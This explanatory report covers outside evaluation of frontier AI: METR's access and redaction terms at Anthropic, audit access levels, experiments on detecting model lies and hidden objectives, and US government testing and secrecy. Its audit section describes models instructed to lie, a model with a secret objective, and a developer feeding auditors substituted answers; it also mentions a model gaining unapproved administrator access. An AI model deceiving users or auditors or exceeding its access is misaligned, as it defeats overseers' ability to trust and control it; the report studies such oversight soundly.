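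On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for six METR employees who would work in its offices. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that the six can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

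A power to redact is weaker than a veto, but how much weaker depends on what the company may cut. If it can remove only a server's address or a customer's name, readers lose little. If it can remove any non-public information, it may be able to take out the evidence and leave the conclusion standing alone. METR's engagements in 2026 show how much the terms vary:

| Engagement | What METR saw | What the company could do to the report |
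|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, with no editorial control |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face inquiry, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
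| Review of Anthropic on automated research, November | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that this had happened |

Anthropic's veto in the October review is in tension with its statement that evaluators it already knows decide what to publish. METR had agreed to that review before the new terms, and Anthropic did not use the veto.

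### When outsiders cannot see the evidence

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. The report has a public version and a fuller internal one, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

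The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, with no way to correct the mistake. METR's reviewers also relied on what Anthropic chose to include, because they saw the internal report but none of the records behind it.

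METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an accompanying assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

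Readers can see the estimate, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, and said it had not observed such a speed-up from current ones.

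Each of these reviews gave outsiders more evidence than they had before, although in November they had to take METR's word for much of it. METR may disclose that a company redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers can at least see where they are relying on trust. If they know that the main evidence is missing, they can give the conclusion less weight. Without that disclosure, they might not be able to tell a heavily redacted report from a complete one.

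### Money and personal ties

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Critics answer that an evaluator can be too close to a company without taking its money. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading companies. Some also object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation and has long warned about dangers from AI.

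One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the inquiry had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing their models.

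*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it applied the same standard. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

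The reply that the community is small explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An investigator may be unconsciously reluctant to embarrass a friend, or a company where a spouse might one day work. METR's reports do contain conclusions that OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to dislike, which suggests that the ties don't decide the findings. But the ties could still influence smaller choices, such as how strongly to word a criticism, and METR admits that its relations with companies had some effect on such choices at OpenAI.

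Donors can create a similar problem. An evaluator might refuse all money from a developer and still depend on a foundation whose founder owns shares in that developer. A rule against company payments would not cover this, so an evaluator should disclose its donors as well as its clients. Accountancy firms also limit personal conflicts by moving people off particular jobs. A large evaluator could do the same, but it would be much harder for one with a few dozen specialists who all know people at the leading companies.

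### Levels of access

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still reach the wrong answer if it has too little access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

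With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, but cannot inspect its internals. The company may still give the evaluator more access than ordinary users have, by providing a version that never refuses or switching off the filters around the model.

Grey-box access includes some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word and the activations, which are the values passed between the network's layers as it works on an answer. The probabilities can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a model would give a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator with black-box access would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact reply directly, but the calculation doesn't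 cover other wordings of the same reply.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect everything inside a model and retrain it. The evaluator can then test whether a little extra training brings back an ability that the developer tried to suppress.

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access with the information that a company provides, and define three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be enough |
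|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The information might include a description of the training data, the results of the company's own tests and details of its safeguards. An evaluator who knows what the company has already tried can look for what it missed. Evaluators also need time, and Charnock and colleagues found that they had anywhere from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the British institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days an evaluator can run tests it already has, but will struggle to design new ones or investigate a strange result.

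The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what this means in practice. The three levels of access are an attempt to specify it. Charnock and colleagues match them to terms in the code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes.

Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the company. Researchers have worked out hidden details of a model's design from its word probabilities alone. An evaluator that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. But setting these up takes staff time, and few people at AI companies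 have experience with them.

These access levels were designed for testing dangerous abilities. An inquiry into a company's conduct needs other evidence, such as interviews and records of decisions, because white-box access to a model would not reveal that a manager had ignored a warning about it.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The level depends on factors including the auditor's access, how far the auditor has to take the company's word, and how much of the company the auditor examines.

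AAL-1, the lowest level, corresponds to the best of what evaluators were doing in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company, including those from models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

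At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, auditors would take still less for granted, until at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. The Hugging Face inquiry shows how far away AAL-4 is. The investigators had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, that its own researchers could not use the main model, and that a model first gained administrator access to the system hosting the message board on 26 June. They had no particular reason to doubt these claims, but they could not have proved them.

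Because even a high-level audit can go out of date, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

### How much access is enough

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more access makes audits better. They varied how much of the model an auditor can see, how many queries it can make, and how much computing power it has for analysing the answers. Instead of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. The number of adjustable values in the probe represented its computing power. They ran each combination of resources 64 times to allow for chance.

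For the first task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that take five numbers about an imaginary person and answer yes or no. They made some fair and others unfair to varying degrees. The probe received between 4 and 100 of a classifier's answers and had to estimate the classifier's parity gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups.

Data and computing power mattered most. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Making the probe larger reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while letting the probe see inside the classifier reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a parity gap depends only on a model's answers, so an auditor with enough of them can measure it without knowing what produced them. With four queries, two for each group, a simple count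 can only give a gap of 0, 50 or 100 points, while 100 queries allow steps of 2 points.

The second task gave a different result. A dishonest developer received a query about one person and returned the model's response for another, and the probe had to tell these substituted responses from honest ones. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers and chose as each substitute the most similar person for whom the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

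They scored the probe using AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised this by 0.08 on average. The layer of the network closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. Full access therefore brought the average to about 0.69, which is much better than guessing but still far from reliable.

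An auditor can measure a fairness gap from a model's answers alone only if the answers are genuine. A developer that knows which queries come from the auditor could return answers that make the model look fair, and more queries would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The auditor can guard against this by looking inside the model, or by testing the public product through ordinary accounts that the developer cannot distinguish from those of other users. In this respect, an outsider with no special access may be better placed than one with special access that the developer controls.

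For the third task Goyal and colleagues moved to real language models. They used four whose weights are public, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, the largest with 72 billion weights. The probe read a question and a reply and had to judge whether the reply was a lie. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and answered wrongly about something that it otherwise got right. These are the average scores:

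| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| **No access to hidden layers** | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| **Access to one hidden layer** | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Further layers added 0.01 or less each to the score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. A developer that refuses to open the whole model could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by opening one layer. But results varied a good deal between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, where deeper access also kept improving the score. A single rule on access may therefore not suit every model.

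The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, a model picks a different answer from its usual one because the user has harmful aims. The probes for two of the models did no better than chance on these lies. More training data often made the scores on new lies worse, probably because the probes had learned details of one kind of lie. A developer could honestly report a score of 0.99 for a lie detector that might still miss the lies that matter.

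These figures have several limitations. The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny compared with a language model, and the data are artificial. The lies come from a benchmark, and the models were instructed to tell them. A better auditing method might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. The setup covers only questions with a known right answer, whereas a real auditor often does not know in advance what the problem is. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a secret objective and had teams look for it. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

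Even so, the experiments are a good reason to state the purpose of any request for more access. A city that wants to know whether a benefits chatbot treats men and women alike may do better to pay for thousands of queries than to negotiate for access to the model's internals. It would probably need access to the internals to find out whether a model is deceiving its users or a vendor is deceiving its auditor.

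### Embedded evaluators and other remedies

Embedded evaluation gives outsiders the most access, and the prospect of it has already improved one company's own work. Before METR had examined anything, assembling transcripts to share with it led Anthropic to find the fourth of its hacking incidents, which its first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

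The weakness of embedded evaluation is that the company chooses the evaluators and can ask them to leave. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. The Next Web reported that Anthropic pays Faculty, and that Anthropic said this was not how such arrangements should work. OpenAI's first embedded assessors include Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI announced the agreements without mentioning its chief executive's earlier promise of fuller access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

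A clearinghouse could keep an evaluator's income from depending on whether a developer likes its findings. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and assign one to each job. Evaluators could then criticize a developer without losing their next contract, and developers could not pick a lenient evaluator. The clearinghouse would still be exposed to pressure, because the developers that fund it may try to influence whom it accredits.

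Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They ask governments to require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

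Some legislators have begun to require audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, these developers must commission independent audits of their compliance with the law and publish summaries. Because they commission the audits themselves, they will still have a good deal of influence over who does them. AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, supported the bill and has run a pilot audit to show how a company could give auditors access safely.

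The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would set national audit requirements for frontier developers. Anthropic later drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes that bill as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. A federal act that overrides state law could also replace the Illinois audits with something weaker.

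The quickest change may come from a voluntary agreement, the White House accord of September 2026. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report from September. Having the companies hire their own auditors is the usual answer to the first of the four questions. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

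## Government testing and the decision not to publish it

The US government has its own testers at CAISSI, so it does not have to rely on auditors hired by the companies. CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as CAISI, its name during most of the events described here. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

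The public can read very few of these evaluations. NIST's news page lists three evaluations of particular models up to that date. Two cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the third is a joint test with the British institute from the time of the AI Safety Institute. The exact share published is unknown, because the page may be incomplete and the figure of 40 may include several tests of one model. But CAISI was apparently keeping most of its results private well before the reported order to stop publishing.

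### An evaluation that anyone can read

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because it could run the model on cloud computers it chose. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, to make sure a faulty installation was not lowering the model's scores.

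CAISI then used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine had questions that were not public. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The other was PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
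|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| **Combined score** | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

An average of these percentages would mean little, because some of the benchmarks are much harder than others. CAISI instead combined them with item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

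p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

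By this measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI committed to its set in advance and so could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. The model was only 1 point behind Opus 4.6 on the public science test but 16 and 17 points behind on the two tests with private questions. Contamination might explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the model was also 14 points behind on the hacking test, which is public.

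Publication also lets readers find weaknesses in CAISI's work. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so the three mathematics tests, on which every model scored at least 90%, together counted as much as the single test of abstract reasoning. A different weighting would have produced a different lag. CAISI also estimated the model's hacking score from only some of the tasks. As a US government body, it has an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind, although it did report that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

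### From the May agreements to the June instruction

Four days after that report, CAISI announced its agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements replaced earlier ones and allowed testing in classified facilities, with evaluators from other parts of the government. NIST noted that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Nextgov/FCW reported the same day, in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, that the administration was already considering an executive order on testing models before release.

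Later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In December the announcement was also missing from the list on NIST's news page, although NIST had emailed it to subscribers.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources who expected CAISI to go on testing models and sharing results inside the government. One of the officials behind the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. A White House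 spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The third section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to design a new system for reviewing models. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The departments had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI.

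A developer that has nearly finished a new model can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeds a certain threshold. The government measures that ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The government helps the developer choose these partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

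A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The draft had also left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The process also does not test for political bias or mistakes in office work.

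Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using the relevant section to create a licence or permit for new models. But the government can put pressure on developers in other ways. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) warned in a letter that customers might turn to Chinese models if an opaque government process could suddenly cut off access to American ones.

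The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly unclear on this point. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" for designating a model, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the decision about a particular model, or both. The federation reads it as both. The paper also points out that the order includes no public criteria for trusted partners.

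The federation proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work under contract to the Defense Department, assess models before the agencies decide. Because these centres depend on the department that includes the NSA and not on money from AI developers, they would be a better check on the companies than on the government.

The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not require them to publish any results or the names of the models they have designated. Outsiders could not examine these assessments as they can examine CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

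### What the centre has published since June

CAISI's next public evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 17 July, less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s story. The 21-page report on another Chinese model includes scores, margins of error and descriptions of the tests, and is more detailed than the May report on DeepSeek. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which evaluates a third Chinese company's model.

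In early December, NIST's news page also listed an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and two pieces of guidance. One is on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the other is a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. None of the evaluations since June has an American model as its subject.

Even so, CAISI has published some measurements of American models' hacking ability, because it used those models for comparison in its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI ran the American models with their outer filters switched off, which ordinary users cannot do.

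The halt was clearly not total, since for Chinese models it either ended by mid-July or never applied. Its effect on American models is harder to judge because NIST's news page shows no evaluation devoted to an American model even in the year before the instruction, at least under the CAISI name. The instruction may have blocked reports on American models that were ready to publish, or there may have been no such reports.

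Nobody could have detected the pause from the dates of the reports. CAISI's two DeepSeek evaluations were seven months apart, at a time when no instruction was known to be in force, but the GLM-5.2 report came only 11 weeks after the second. Without the leak to the *Journal*, that shorter gap would have made the centre seem unusually busy in the summer of 2026.

The topics in the reports have also changed:

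| Released | Model | Main topics | Results on censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Several from DeepSeek | Performance, cost, security, use worldwide | Yes |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capabilities, cost | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capabilities, safeguards, resistance to hijacking | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking ability and safeguards | No |

The first of these, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, warned that censorship in DeepSeek's models might pose risks to developers and consumers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. But by 1 May, a month before the executive order, the reports no longer covered censorship, so the June instruction cannot have been the original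 reason for the omission. CAISI may have stopped testing for censorship, or may still be testing and keeping the results private.

The two July reports also show how outsiders can check published work. The GLM-5.2 report gives that model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the Kimi K3 report gives it 24% and does not explain the change. A researcher who wants to use the figures therefore knows to ask about the difference. It does not affect the main finding, since Kimi K3 scored 32% and the best American models did much better than either model. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29.

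### Letters to the government

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He supported the NSA's new role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that other researchers benefit from open findings, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks later, which was more or less what Budd had asked for, although there is no evidence that his letter was the reason.

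The agencies finished their framework for reviewing models on 1 August, 60 days after the order, and the administration decided to keep it confidential. The AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry, relayed a report that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would see the details. According to The Next Web, this preview largely excluded smaller companies and developers of open-source models. A small developer would therefore find it hard to tell what the government expects of it, even though its largest competitors know.

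On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick asking for the specific reasons for blocking CAISI's reports and removing documentation of its testing agreements (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He cited the Kimi K3 report at length, so he evidently did not think CAISI had stopped publishing altogether.

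A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wrote to President Trump in September. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) puts their number at more than two dozen, and Rocco's press release puts it at 28. In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other groups praise the administration's efforts on AI but ask it to publish the framework and develop it openly. They asked for the rules of the testing process, which the government could release without revealing any test questions.

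### The lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) had already tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with some exceptions. On 7 August it asked four agencies for the full text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process. It wanted a quick answer because, according to its later complaint, new models were already going through the review and the records would lose their value within weeks.

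The agencies had produced nothing by the end of August. According to a court declaration by Protect Democracy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the requests. The White House science office replied that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked the group to paste the text into an email. The National Cyber Director's office had not answered an appeal.

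Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The science office released 132 pages within about two weeks. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out almost everything of interest. The pages showed little more than that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

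The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but it did not produce the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office afterwards wrote to the group declining to hand over key documents. Cairncross, who heads that office, had helped to stop CAISI's reports in June.

### Closer to the White House

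CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly during these months. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting director since then.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a story in The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited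 Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that critics worry the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but its statement mentioned the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

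The same story's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad, because the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports had been public since July. Its account of the new reporting line is more credible, because it fits what The Information reported a month earlier, citing other officials. The two stories differ on how formal the arrangement is.

The move changes little legally, because the Commerce Department also answers to the president, but it puts the testers under two officials who helped shape the policy of secrecy or took part in discussions of it. If one of them asked the centre to soften a finding, outsiders would probably not notice, because they seldom see the centre's findings.

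The centre's present duties are not written into law, and neither the companies nor other agencies have to act on its results. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for an administration to abolish or neglect the centre. Whether the centre could publish more would still depend on the law's provisions on publication.

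### What the British institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute is also a government body that relies on voluntary access and cannot block a model, but it publishes evaluations of named American models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one that used 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, as well as longer simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute had earlier published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

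The British institute is much bigger than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and calculates that the British budget is almost six times as large. It also finds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Both institutes test models before release, but the developers' own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer problems, or the companies may not have been free to disclose findings from a partly classified process.

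The British government has less to lose than the American government by publishing results on American models, because it has no frontier developers of comparable size to protect. Staffing does not explain the difference in what CAISI and the British institute publish, since CAISI had enough people to complete more than 40 evaluations and write long reports on Chinese models. Distance from politicians does not explain it either, since the British institute publishes results on American models despite its own ties to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

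The UK AI Security Institute also keeps some of its work private. Its report on models with public weights gives results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and draws on internal tests from 2025. The institute mostly leaves the details of its attacks on safeguards to the developers, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Readers cannot work out what share of its work it publishes without knowing how many tests it has kept private. It also cannot publish results for models it never gets to test, such as those Anthropic declined to submit in the autumn of 2026.

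## What is known about the testing of models governments use

A government-deployed model is one that public employees use in their work or that a public body offers to citizens, for example as a chatbot on a benefits website. American and British government testers run models in the form that developers give them or that anyone can download. An official may use the same model with different instructions, filters and files, sometimes on a network that no outside tester can reach. How far a published test applies to a government-deployed model depends largely on which form of the model the government has bought.

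### The public product, the government version and the classified network

Some agencies buy the same models that any business can buy. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* describes a September 2025 agreement that lets American agencies buy xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. If an agency uses the same version and settings as the public, published test results apply to its system about as well as to any other customer's. The results become less useful once the vendor updates the model, or the agency adds its own instructions or connects the model to its case files.

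Other agencies use a government version, which the vendor has configured or retrained for government work. One example is ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon offers on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, quotes officials who call it a familiar commercial product "tailored to warfighter needs". That description doesn't specify whether OpenAI changed the model's weights, its standing instructions, its filters or only the computers it runs on. If only the computers changed, nearly every public result should still apply. If OpenAI loosened the filters so that soldiers could ask about explosives, a programming score would still apply, but a red team's findings about the public filters would not. If OpenAI retrained the model, all of these results could change.

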